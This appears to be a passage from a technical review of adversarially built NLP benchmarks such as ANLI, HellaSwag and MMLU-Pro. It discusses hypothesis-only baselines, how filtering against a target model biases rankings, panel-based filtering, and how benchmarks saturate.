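|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
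| BERT: the same and ANLI | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| RoBERTa: the same, FEVER and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| RoBERTa: the same and round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| RoBERTa: the same and round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| XLNet: all of the above | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 55.1% | 52.0% |

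Always giving the most common label would score about 33%. BERT scored zero in the first round because that test set contains only items that this same BERT model got wrong. The RoBERTa models targeted in the second and third rounds scored about 20% on those rounds' tests for a similar reason. They didn't score zero because each item had fooled only one randomly chosen member of the group.

Training on a round's data greatly improved the score on that round's test. When the team added the second round's training examples, RoBERTa's score on that round rose from 19.3% to 44.3%, but its score on the third round stayed at about 20%. The low third-round score is partly due to selection, since the writers for that round kept only items that fooled this version of RoBERTa.

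The reserved annotators' items test for the reliance on individual writers' habits that Geva and colleagues found. The ANLI team called the differences small and concluded that its models didn't rely too heavily on individual writing styles. The table suggests a modest effect. Models with no ANLI training scored about the same on the reserved annotators' items as on the whole test, so those items weren't unusually hard. After training on all three rounds, BERT scored 4.2 points lower on them and RoBERTa 4.0 points lower. For RoBERTa, that is about a fifth of its advantage over guessing on the whole test. The whole-test score includes the reserved items, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers is larger than these figures.

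### Scores without the premise

The team also ran a hypothesis-only baseline, with a striking result.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full input, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only, all data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only, ANLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
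| XLNet, full input, all data | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| XLNet, hypothesis only | 47.8% | 48.5% | 43.8% |

RoBERTa scored only 2.6 points higher with the premise than without it in the second round, and 1.6 points higher in the third. With tests of 1,000 and 1,200 items, each score is uncertain by about three points, so these gaps could be due to chance. Another table in the paper gives slightly lower scores for RoBERTa with the premise, 48.4% and 42.7%, which would eliminate the third-round gap.

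On the ANLI test sets, the best model of the time couldn't beat one that saw only the hypothesis. *Adversarial NLI* considers two explanations, that the test sets are very difficult or that the training data is bad. To rule out bad training data, the team trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. The model got about 86% on MultiNLI, so the data did teach the task, and the team concluded that the difficulty of the test sets explained the result.

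A model without the premise should score about 33% by guessing, but such models scored between 41% and 51% after training on ANLI. The hypotheses must therefore contain clues to their labels, even though the test could be very difficult for a model that reads the premise. In the second and third rounds, models without the premise achieved more than 80% of the full model's advantage over guessing.

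Adversarial collection may even have created the clues. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on ANLI, and slightly worse in the second round, so the clues it had learned from the older datasets no longer helped. Some of them may have reversed, as Gururangan and colleagues warned could happen when dataset builders delete easy items. In one first-round example, the hypothesis is that a university hospital "have still not integrated the three essential components" of a health center. BERT chose contradiction, perhaps because of the word "not", but the right label was entailment. If many of the examples that fooled the model are like this one, "not" becomes evidence against contradiction.

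The similar scores don't prove that the full RoBERTa model didn't use the premise. The writers had selected items that RoBERTa mislabeled when given the premise, so the premise had little chance to raise its score. XLNet was never a target, but the premise raised its score by only 2.2 and 4.5 points in the last two rounds, so it may share some of RoBERTa's weaknesses. Comparing individual answers would be more informative than comparing totals, since two models with the same score may be right about different items.

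### What kinds of inference fooled the models

The team had a linguist classify 500 development items from each round by the kinds of inference they require. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended this to all 3,200 development items, which took the annotator several hundred hours. An item can have several tags, and a tag applies only if a person would need that kind of inference to find the label.

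| Type of inference | Examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | negation, comparison, synonyms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | wordplay, changed word order, implied meanings | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | outside facts, plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
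| Label error | the linguist rejected the label | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The smaller analysis found a similar fall in numerical items, from 38% in the first round to 32% in the second and 17% in the third. Williams and colleagues suggest that the target model may have got better with numbers after training on the first round, so fewer numerical attacks would have succeeded.

The change of texts better explains why the share of numerical inferences fell in the third round. Wikipedia supplied every passage in the first two rounds but only a sixth of the third round's development items. Numerical inferences appear in 39.7% of all the Wikipedia items but only 3.5% of those based on fiction, since Wikipedia articles often begin with dates. The published percentages imply that about 80 of the third round's 200 Wikipedia items, or 40%, involved numerical inferences, the same share as in the earlier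 rounds. The model therefore still got numerical inferences wrong about as often relative to other kinds.

The tags describe only the attacks that succeeded. An inference type may be common because the model handles it badly or because writers tried it often. Telling these explanations apart would require tagging the failed attempts in a similar way. The tags also depend heavily on one person's judgment. A second linguist classified 200 items and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about broad types and 75% about narrower ones. The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement is higher for rare tags. If two people each apply a tag to a random 10% of items, they will agree on about 82% of them.

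The low rate of label errors suggests that the verification worked. About half the apparent model errors in the later rounds failed verification, but the linguist rejected only 2 to 3% of the labels on those that passed, and about another 3% were ambiguous. Some labels were correct at first but became outdated. One hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders*, the title of a 1978 film and its 2004 remake, "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". Its label is entailment, which was right in 2019. Anyone who reuses the dataset has to allow for such items, and anyone building a new one should ask writers to avoid hypotheses that depend on the current date.

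### Whether adversarial examples are better training data

The ANLI team wanted to build a test and also to collect examples that would make models more reliable. RoBERTa trained only on ANLI's 163,000 examples matched the 86% on MultiNLI that BERT reached with 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. The team considered this impressive, but the comparison can't show that an adversarial example improves a model more than an ordinary one does, because RoBERTa is the stronger model and scored 90.8% when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.

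Results are more encouraging on several existing stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's other training data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 69.2% to 82.4%. On sentences from MultiNLI's matched genres, it raised the score from 81.6% to 87.0% for antonyms and from 65.2% to 71.2% for misleading word overlap. It made no difference on the hard part of SNLI, which contains the examples that the hypothesis-only baseline gets wrong. ANLI's many numerical examples may explain the large gain on numerical reasoning, but the team didn't test whether the same amount of new non-adversarial data would have helped as much.

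In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups. All three wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages, but one group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote without a model. Base pay was the same for every group, and workers earned 15 cents extra for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

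The researchers made two training sets from the BERT group's questions, one containing only questions that had fooled the model and the other a random sample of all the questions. They made a third from questions written without a model. All three had the same number of questions for each passage, about 11,300 in total. They then tested models on three older adversarial datasets and on 12 other question-answering datasets. The table shows average scores, counting only answers that exactly match the expected words.

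| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, other tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 16.9% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Random choice from writers trying to fool BERT | 19.5% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Written without a model | 17.7% | 33.2% | 24.3% | 43.9% |

Training on adversarial questions clearly helped RoBERTa on adversarial tests. On the other 12 datasets, both models did better on average after training on ordinary questions. An exception was DROP, a reading test with many numerical questions, where RoBERTa scored 38.1% after training on the random adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. DROP's question writers also had to fool a model.

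The questions that fooled BERT were worse training data than a random sample of the same writers' questions. One reason may be that writers concentrated on the kinds of questions that fooled the model. In the development set, only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Another may be that some questions were wrong or unanswerable. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, and ANLI's results suggest that a full check would have rejected many of the apparent model errors. These are reasons to include examples that fail to fool the model in the training data too, as ANLI did.

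In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued that judging the method takes more than a few rounds. They ran 20 rounds of NLI collection in each of three conditions: no model, a fixed RoBERTa model, and a RoBERTa model that they retrained after every round. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, entailed or not entailed. At least three other workers checked every hypothesis. NLI researchers wrote the test set without a model.

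After the first four rounds, the examples written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the retrained-model condition was ahead with 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Its model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. The order was the same when they trained ALBERT, a different model, on the finished datasets, but the difference was smaller:

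| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the check, of 11,000 | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| ALBERT's score on the experts' test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Hypothesis-only score | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Most common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

The adversarial hypotheses were more varied and complex. Wallace and colleagues also report that they had fewer artifacts, because hypothesis-only scores were lower. Part of that drop comes from more balanced labels. On examples written without a target model, the hypothesis-only model scored about 17 points higher than always choosing the most common label. After twenty rounds of writing against a retrained model, it still scored about 15 points higher.

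These results are compatible with those of the question-answering study. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, left most questions unchecked and tested on unfamiliar kinds of text, whereas Wallace and colleagues ran many rounds, checked everything and tested on the same ten passages. When Wallace and colleagues tested on HANS and MultiNLI instead, models from all three conditions scored about the same, and no better than the starting model. An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and in this experiment the extra spending improved accuracy only on passages that the writers had already covered.

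## Whether a test built against one model is a fair test of others

ANLI's test sets contain only examples that a target model got wrong, so the target is bound to score badly on them, whatever its ability. Other models' scores are also hard to interpret because they depend partly on how closely each model's mistakes resemble the target's.

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 800 of 1,000 raw questions correctly, and the builder keeps only the 200 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on this test. B's score is:

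B's score = 1 − (questions that both models get wrong / questions that A gets wrong)

| Model | Kept questions it gets wrong | Score on the finished test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0% |
| B, if its errors are independent of A's | 40 | 80% |
| B, if it shares 160 of A's errors | 160 | 20% |

If the errors are independent, B gets about 20% of any group of questions wrong, including these 200, so its score stays at 80%. If B makes mostly the same mistakes as A, its score drops to 20%. The models in all three rows are equally accurate on the raw questions, but their scores on the finished test differ by up to 80 points. If the builder had used B as the target, B would have scored 0% and A would have scored higher.

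For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues had crowd workers write reading-comprehension questions to fool one of three models: BiDAF (an older model that uses LSTMs), BERT or RoBERTa. Each model scored zero on its own test questions because only questions that fooled it were kept. The researchers then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The retrained models scored 12%, 19% and 16% respectively, so some of the questions had fooled the original models only because of chance differences in training.

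They also trained all three models on 10,000 ordinary questions from SQuAD, an existing reading test, and compared them on each set. The table shows how often each model's answers exactly matched the expected words.

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 40.9% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
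| BERT | 69.4% | 35.1% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| RoBERTa | 68.6% | 37.7% | 20.8% | 11.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same on ordinary questions. RoBERTa leads by 5 points on questions selected because BERT got them wrong, but that lead disappears on the set built the same way against RoBERTa. BiDAF, a much weaker model, does badly on the sets built against each of the three models. The choice of target model therefore affected the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, which are closely matched, but didn't hide a large difference in ability.

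### Why ANLI and HellaSwag seem to disagree

The RoBERTa models that ANLI targeted in its second and third rounds scored about 20% on those rounds' tests, well below the 33% expected from guessing. *Adversarial NLI* points out that BERT and XLNet did better and infers that the three models have different weaknesses. But the BERT and XLNet models in that comparison had trained on all three rounds of ANLI, whereas the targets had seen only the earlier rounds. The paper's results also allow a fairer comparison:

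| Model and training data | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, the target | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI and earlier ANLI rounds | 32.6% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MultiNLI only | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scored almost 5 points lower than the target on MultiNLI but 13 points higher in both rounds. It still only reached chance, so the examples were hard for it too. The RoBERTa model in the last row was never a target, but it also scored below chance. Sharing a pretrained model with the target was apparently enough to lower its score.

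A similar pattern appears among models trained on all the training data. RoBERTa scores 6 points higher than XLNet on the first round, where BERT was the target, but 2 and 4 points lower on the second and third rounds, where RoBERTa was the target.

*HellaSwag* seems to show that filtering against a model need not put it at a disadvantage to others. BERT-Large was used to filter the dataset, yet it scored higher than any other model tested. Similarly, WinoGrande was filtered with RoBERTa, which then beat BERT by 14 points.

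Several differences in procedure could explain this. HellaSwag's filter replaced distractors instead of selecting questions that BERT got wrong, so BERT did not have to fail on any particular question. Retraining BERT in every round also kept the questions from reflecting the mistakes of a single trained copy. The later human checks then made the video questions much easier for BERT.

The most important difference may be what the model learned after the examples were selected. ANLI's target models had finished training before anyone wrote the examples for their round. The BERT-Large in HellaSwag's results had trained on the finished dataset, for ten passes rather than the three used in filtering, so it could learn whatever clues remained. ANLI's RoBERTa also improved greatly on the second round once it had trained on that round's data. The model that scored closest to BERT on HellaSwag was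 GPT, which had generated the distractors and may also have been at a disadvantage because of that.

BERT-Large scored highest, but it may still have been at a disadvantage, since it might have led by more on a neutral test. On unchecked WikiHow questions, it scored about 20 points lower when BERT-Large was the filter than when BERT-Base was. Part of this drop may be unfair to BERT-Large, and part may come from questions that are harder for every model. Separating the two would require results from other models on both versions, which the HellaSwag paper doesn't report.

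### Eighteen filters, eighteen models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran that kind of comparison on a large scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 pretrained models both as a filter and as a model to be tested. The models ranged from MiniBERTa, a tiny model that scored 60% on MultiNLI, to versions of Microsoft's later DeBERTa that scored about 91%. They also included BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA. The four tasks were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense tests, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

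Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite by training its classifiers only on training examples, then using them to delete easy validation examples. The models they tested were trained separately on unfiltered data. Unlike the earlier AFLite experiments on SNLI, this design isolates the effect of filtering the test. They repeated the fine-tuning and the filtering three times each and averaged the results.

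Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for the models tested. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model had filtered it. On some tasks, however, the very weakest models did slightly better as the filter got stronger. Perhaps a strong filter leaves in some questions that only a weak model gets right.

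The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to score higher, though their order varied. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the strongest filters badly scrambled the rankings.

Random variation could explain much of the scrambling of the ranking. The 18 models' scores span only about 10 points, so neighbors in the ranking are on average 0.6 points apart. If 2,000 questions remained after filtering, each score would be uncertain by about 2 points. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that rankings should become more disordered as scores approach chance.

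Their other main result is that when a model was tested on data filtered by the same pretrained model, it almost always fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. Chance is a poor explanation, because random variation would have moved some models up. This is good evidence that filtering with a model puts that model at a disadvantage, at least when it hasn't been trained on the filtered data.

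Stronger filters also left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled, so a small difference in score could depend on which model happened to match the disputed labels.

Phang and colleagues also tested the 18 models on ANLI without training them on it. On the second and third rounds, most scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Only two of the 18 had been targets when ANLI was collected, so the researchers drew weaker conclusions about adversarial data collection than about filtering.

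### Bowman and Dahl's argument

Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI and was one of Phang's co-authors, had made a broader case against these methods a few months earlier. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, use "adversarial filtering" for any method that selects examples a model gets wrong, including ANLI's. They accept that existing benchmarks were too easy and full of artifacts, but they argue that selecting a model's errors is the wrong remedy. Their argument has six steps:

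1. A benchmark is useful only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
2. For this to hold, the benchmark has to cover the full range of language and skills that the task requires.
3. Selecting a model's errors can remove whole skills from the test, because the model already has them.
4. It also removes the questions that would expose a new model's different mistakes. A new model can therefore reach the top by making different errors instead of fewer.
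5. Collecting a model's errors is therefore not sufficient for a good benchmark. Anyone could build a test on which an imperfect model scores zero, however good the model is.
6. It isn't necessary either, because builders can make ordinary benchmarks better designed, more accurately labeled and larger.

The earlier example of 1,000 raw questions can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose a model C correctly answers only 400 of the 800 questions that A got right, but 150 of the 200 that A got wrong. C scores 55% on the raw questions, far below A or B. On the finished test it scores 75%, ahead of both A and a version of B that shares most of A's errors.

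Some evidence supports the third step. Compared with SQuAD, the questions that Bartolo and colleagues collected against the three targets included fewer that began with "when" and fewer whose answers were dates, names or numbers. The models were already good at matching questions to answers of these types. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises the related concern that many adversarial examples may give too much weight to rare events. This objection applies less to HellaSwag's filter, which changed the distractors but not the contexts.

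The incentive in the fourth step is more speculative. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could gain an advantage by avoiding the text the target model was trained on, but they give no example of this. In Phang's experiment, the models that did best on ANLI's later rounds were also among the best on ordinary tests, so better models still had an advantage, even if differing from the target also helped.

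Bowman and Dahl still suggest using adversarial methods in occasional contests, alongside regular tests on ordinary data. The contests would measure how hard it is for people to fool each of several systems. Each system would face its own attackers, so the test wouldn't be built against any single one.

### Using more than one target

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) reply to several of these objections in their paper on Dynabench, a platform that collects adversarial examples in repeated rounds, as ANLI did. To keep the data from depending too heavily on one model, they recommend using many models with different architectures and random starting points. They concede that nobody can include future models, but expect a varied group of good models to be a reasonable substitute.

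Several newer benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, BigCodeBench-Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, used a panel of models as a filter and dropped questions that too many of the models could answer. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model cannot score higher on the remaining questions when it is on the panel than when an outside model replaces it.

For example, suppose a panel of four keeps a question if fewer than two members answer it correctly. The fourth member's answer matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the question stays if the fourth member is wrong and is removed if it is right. Its answer can therefore only add questions it gets wrong and remove questions it gets right.

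Li used stored answers to simulate panels of different sizes and found that a large panel removes most of the direct penalty for being a member. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the penalty was 4.07 points on a panel of eight but only 0.39 points on a panel of 96. On MMLU, it fell from 6.48 points with eight members to 1.03 with 64.

A large panel helps less if many of its members come from the same model family. In another BigCodeBench experiment, Li compared eight-member panels that had four members from one family with panels that had only one. Other models from that family, which hadn't voted, scored 0.66 points lower on the questions chosen by the panels with four. This effect is small, but models on leaderboards are often less than a point apart.

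MMLU-Pro's panel had eight models, four from the Llama 2 family. Li compared models' scores on all the original MMLU questions with their scores on the questions MMLU-Pro kept. Among 75 models, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random sets of the same size. Most of the changes involved models that scored close to the guessing level on the kept questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range expected by chance.

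Li then added models derived from the panel members and found 36 statistically clear reversals. In all 36, the model that lost its lead was derived from Llama 2. People also reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the filtering, so Li can't attribute the reversals to the panel alone.

### Repeated rounds, human checks and ordinary questions

Kiela and colleagues also argue that repeated rounds correct a benchmark's biases, since annotators will eventually exploit any weakness a model still has. To keep models from losing abilities learned earlier, they recommend evaluating on every round and on good existing tests, perhaps with more weight on recent data.

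*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models mathematically how far repeated adversarial data collection can go. In each round, developers train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, annotators find all its mistakes, and the benchmark's builders mix these into the data for the next round. If ε were zero, no two classifiers would make the same mistake, so a majority vote of three would always be right.

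With imperfect training, a majority vote after three rounds has an error rate of order ε², provided that the starting data is similar enough to the real task. If ε is 10%, this is on the order of 1%. Further rounds may not help, because later classifiers can get wrong what earlier ones got right. If some labels are wrong, the process increasingly collects mislabeled examples. Shirali and colleagues describe a design that combines several such series of rounds and reaches an error of order ε³, but it would be much harder to organize.

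These are worst-case results, and real projects can do better, as Wallace and colleagues' 20-round experiment showed. But even when models keep improving, each round's test is biased against the model it targeted. Pooling the rounds spreads this penalty across models only if the rounds targeted different ones. Two of ANLI's three rounds targeted RoBERTa, which scores 1.4 points below XLNet on the pooled test, although it scores higher than XLNet on SNLI and MultiNLI.

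Human verification removes many wrong labels, but the examples it confirms are still selected because the target model got them wrong. For examples on which people reasonably disagree, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and asking models to predict the distribution of human answers.

Adding ordinary, unselected questions to a test restores some of the skills that selection removes. Kiela and colleagues recommend it so that a test covers both average and difficult cases. However, a single combined score is still biased. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of ordinary questions correctly, and a test consists half of questions A got wrong and half of randomly chosen ordinary questions. A scores 40%, while B scores 80% if its errors are independent of A's and 50% if it shares 80% of them. Reporting the two halves separately avoids this problem, because the models score about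 the same on the ordinary half.

### Choosing questions with one group of models and ranking another

A builder can also use one set of models to choose the questions and rank a different set. Zheng and Yang (2026) did this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* with thousands of models on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They divided the models' owners into two halves, used the answers from one half's models to choose questions, and ranked the other half's models on those questions. They then swapped the halves. This way, no model's own answers helped select the questions used to score it.

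Zheng and Yang selected the questions that least favored one model family over another of similar ability, while keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. The overall rankings hardly changed, but models with close scores often switched places. On HellaSwag, 30.9% of pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed order, compared with 11.4% for random selections of the same size. On WinoGrande, their selection reversed no more pairs than a random one did, but both reversed about a third. A lead of less than a point on either test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even when questions aren't selected for difficulty.

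Separating the groups prevents a model from influencing its own score, but related models with different owners can still end up in both halves. A simpler check is to compare the model families that took part in the filtering with those that didn't. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, makes this comparison and attributes a large difference between the groups to the strength of the Claude and GPT models in the filtering group. Such a comparison can't separate bias from ability unless the two groups perform equally well on unfiltered questions.

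### Which method suits which purpose

A developer who wants to find and fix one model's weaknesses can build the test against that model alone. The unfairness does no harm because the developer isn't ranking the model against others. The next version's score will show how many of the old mistakes remain, but only ordinary questions can show whether it makes new ones.

The fairest way to rank models is to test them on a large random sample of ordinary questions, but this becomes expensive as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

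A test made of difficult questions can reveal differences between strong models with far fewer questions, but each question costs more. Kiela and colleagues estimated that a checked example cost about $1.00 for ANLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Test builders who select for difficulty can reduce the bias by using many unrelated models and by stopping before most scores get so close to chance that rankings become unstable. Replacing weak distractors preserves more of the original subject matter than deleting questions does, but it works only for multiple-choice tests and requires a good source of new distractors.

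The builder also has to decide whether to rank the models that did the filtering. Leaving them out is safest, but they are often the strongest models and the ones readers most want to compare. If they stay in, Li recommends listing them and their relatives separately. Li also asks builders to publish the panel's members, the selection rule and each member's answer to every question, so that others can measure how the filter affects the ranking.

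## How long these benchmarks kept separating strong models

Even a fair ranking is of little use once the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a better kind of model appears. In slides on the same paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

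This definition doesn't use human accuracy. Human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently, and a test can keep separating models after they pass human level.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top models cluster with an index between 0 and 1. It compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with the gap that chance could produce:

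*SE* = √[ ( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅) ) / *n*ᵅ ]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

index = exp(−*R*²)

*SE* is the standard error of the gap, *n* is the number of questions, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of *n*. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the formula uses the square root of *n*. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

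Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, about as many as HellaSwag's validation set, and its top five models score between 95.5% and 94%. The result depends almost entirely on α:

| | Reduced sample (α = 0.5) | Full sample (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.15 points | 0.32 points |
| *R* | 0.48 | 4.76 |
| Index | 0.80 | nearly 0 |
| Category | high | very low |

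The full sample correctly shows that the best model beats the fifth-best on questions like these. The gap is 150 questions, or almost five standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. With 10,000 questions, luck can easily explain gaps of up to about 0.6 points. With the reduced sample, the top five would have to span about 1.9 points to avoid the "high" category.

Akhtar and colleagues reduced the sample because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise rarely count as saturated. They chose α = 0.5 as a compromise, without deriving it from a measurement. When they changed α to 1, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a benchmark can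 still separate its top models.

Readers still have good reason to distrust a lead of 1.5 points, because the standard error covers only chance in the choice of questions. It leaves out the effects of prompt wording, the scoring method and faulty questions, any of which can change a score by more than a point.

The index also does not measure the other half of the definition, how close the top models are to the ceiling. It takes the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. By the paper's definition, it may have stagnated rather than saturated.

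### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the technical reports of large AI developers, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The 60 include HellaSwag, ANLI and WinoGrande, but not SWAG.

Their main findings vary in strength:

- **Age.** About 43% of the benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined many properties.
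- **Size.** Larger tests were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower index.
- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of a similar age. Crowdsourced ones were more saturated, but they were also older.
- **Private test sets.** Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference. The sample has very few private benchmarks, four in one version of the paper and eight in another, so it could easily miss a real benefit.
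- **Answer format.** Tests with written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests.

The finding about expert curation is relevant to SWAG, HellaSwag and ANLI because all three relied on crowd workers. But experts also tend to write harder questions on specialized subjects, so the comparison can't show whether expert-curated benchmarks stay useful longer because of the experts' care or because the material is harder.

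### Score histories

Scores from different years often come from different kinds of test. Until about 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on the benchmark's training set before testing it. They usually give large language models a few-shot test instead, with some solved examples in the prompt but no further training. A zero-shot test has no examples. The table separates these methods, and its ANLI scores are for the third round, the last one collected.

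| Dataset | Date | Model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | ESIM with ELMo | trained on SWAG | 59.2% |
| SWAG | October 2018 | BERT-Large | fine-tuned | 86.3% |
| SWAG | 2020 | DeBERTa-Large | fine-tuned | 90.8% |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | BERT-Large | fine-tuned | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag | July 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 85.2% |
| HellaSwag | May 2020 | GPT-3 | few-shot | 79.3% |
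| HellaSwag | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 10 examples | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | listed March 2026 | best 10-example result | 10 examples | 96.4% |
| ANLI, round 3 | October 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 44.4% |
| ANLI, round 3 | May 2020 | GPT-3 | few-shot | 40.2% |
| ANLI, round 3 | May 2023 | PaLM 2 | 1 example | 67.1% |

After BERT, models had little room left to improve on SWAG. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.8%, above the workers' 88%, but the human sample was too small to show that DeBERTa was better than people.

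Within two months of HellaSwag's release, RoBERTa closed almost 80% of the gap between BERT and people. Closing the rest took nearly four more years, until GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about level with the human score of 95.6%. LLM Stats' *HellaSwag Leaderboard* lists GPT-4's score beside 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus and 93.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The ranking of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on HellaSwag depends heavily on which websites were in the training data and how many examples were in the prompt. Google reported in 2023 that Gemini Ultra, its largest Gemini model, scored 87.8% with 10 examples. After another hundred training steps on web pages matching HellaSwag's training set, it scored 96.0% with one example. That gain of 8.2 points was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the original Gemini Ultra. Google also measured GPT-4 with one example and got 92.3%, three points below OpenAI's figure.

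ANLI stayed difficult for much longer. GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag but only 40.2% on ANLI's third round, and it was close to chance on the first two. GPT-3 was never a target model, so the annotators had not selected items for its particular mistakes. OpenAI found that GPT-3 struggled with inference between two sentences in general, so the format may explain part of its low score. Three years later, Google's PaLM 2 did much better but still got a third of the items wrong.

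ANLI has no independent human score, so the highest achievable accuracy is uncertain. If models stopped improving at 80% or 90%, the remaining errors could reflect either hard inferences or disputed labels.

### Scores above the human baseline

The *HellaSwag* page of LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists four scores above the best 10-example result. The highest, 99.1%, is from an October 2026 run by Cloudflare that presented each question as a decision among the options. According to the site, Cloudflare's results are not comparable with ordinary ones.

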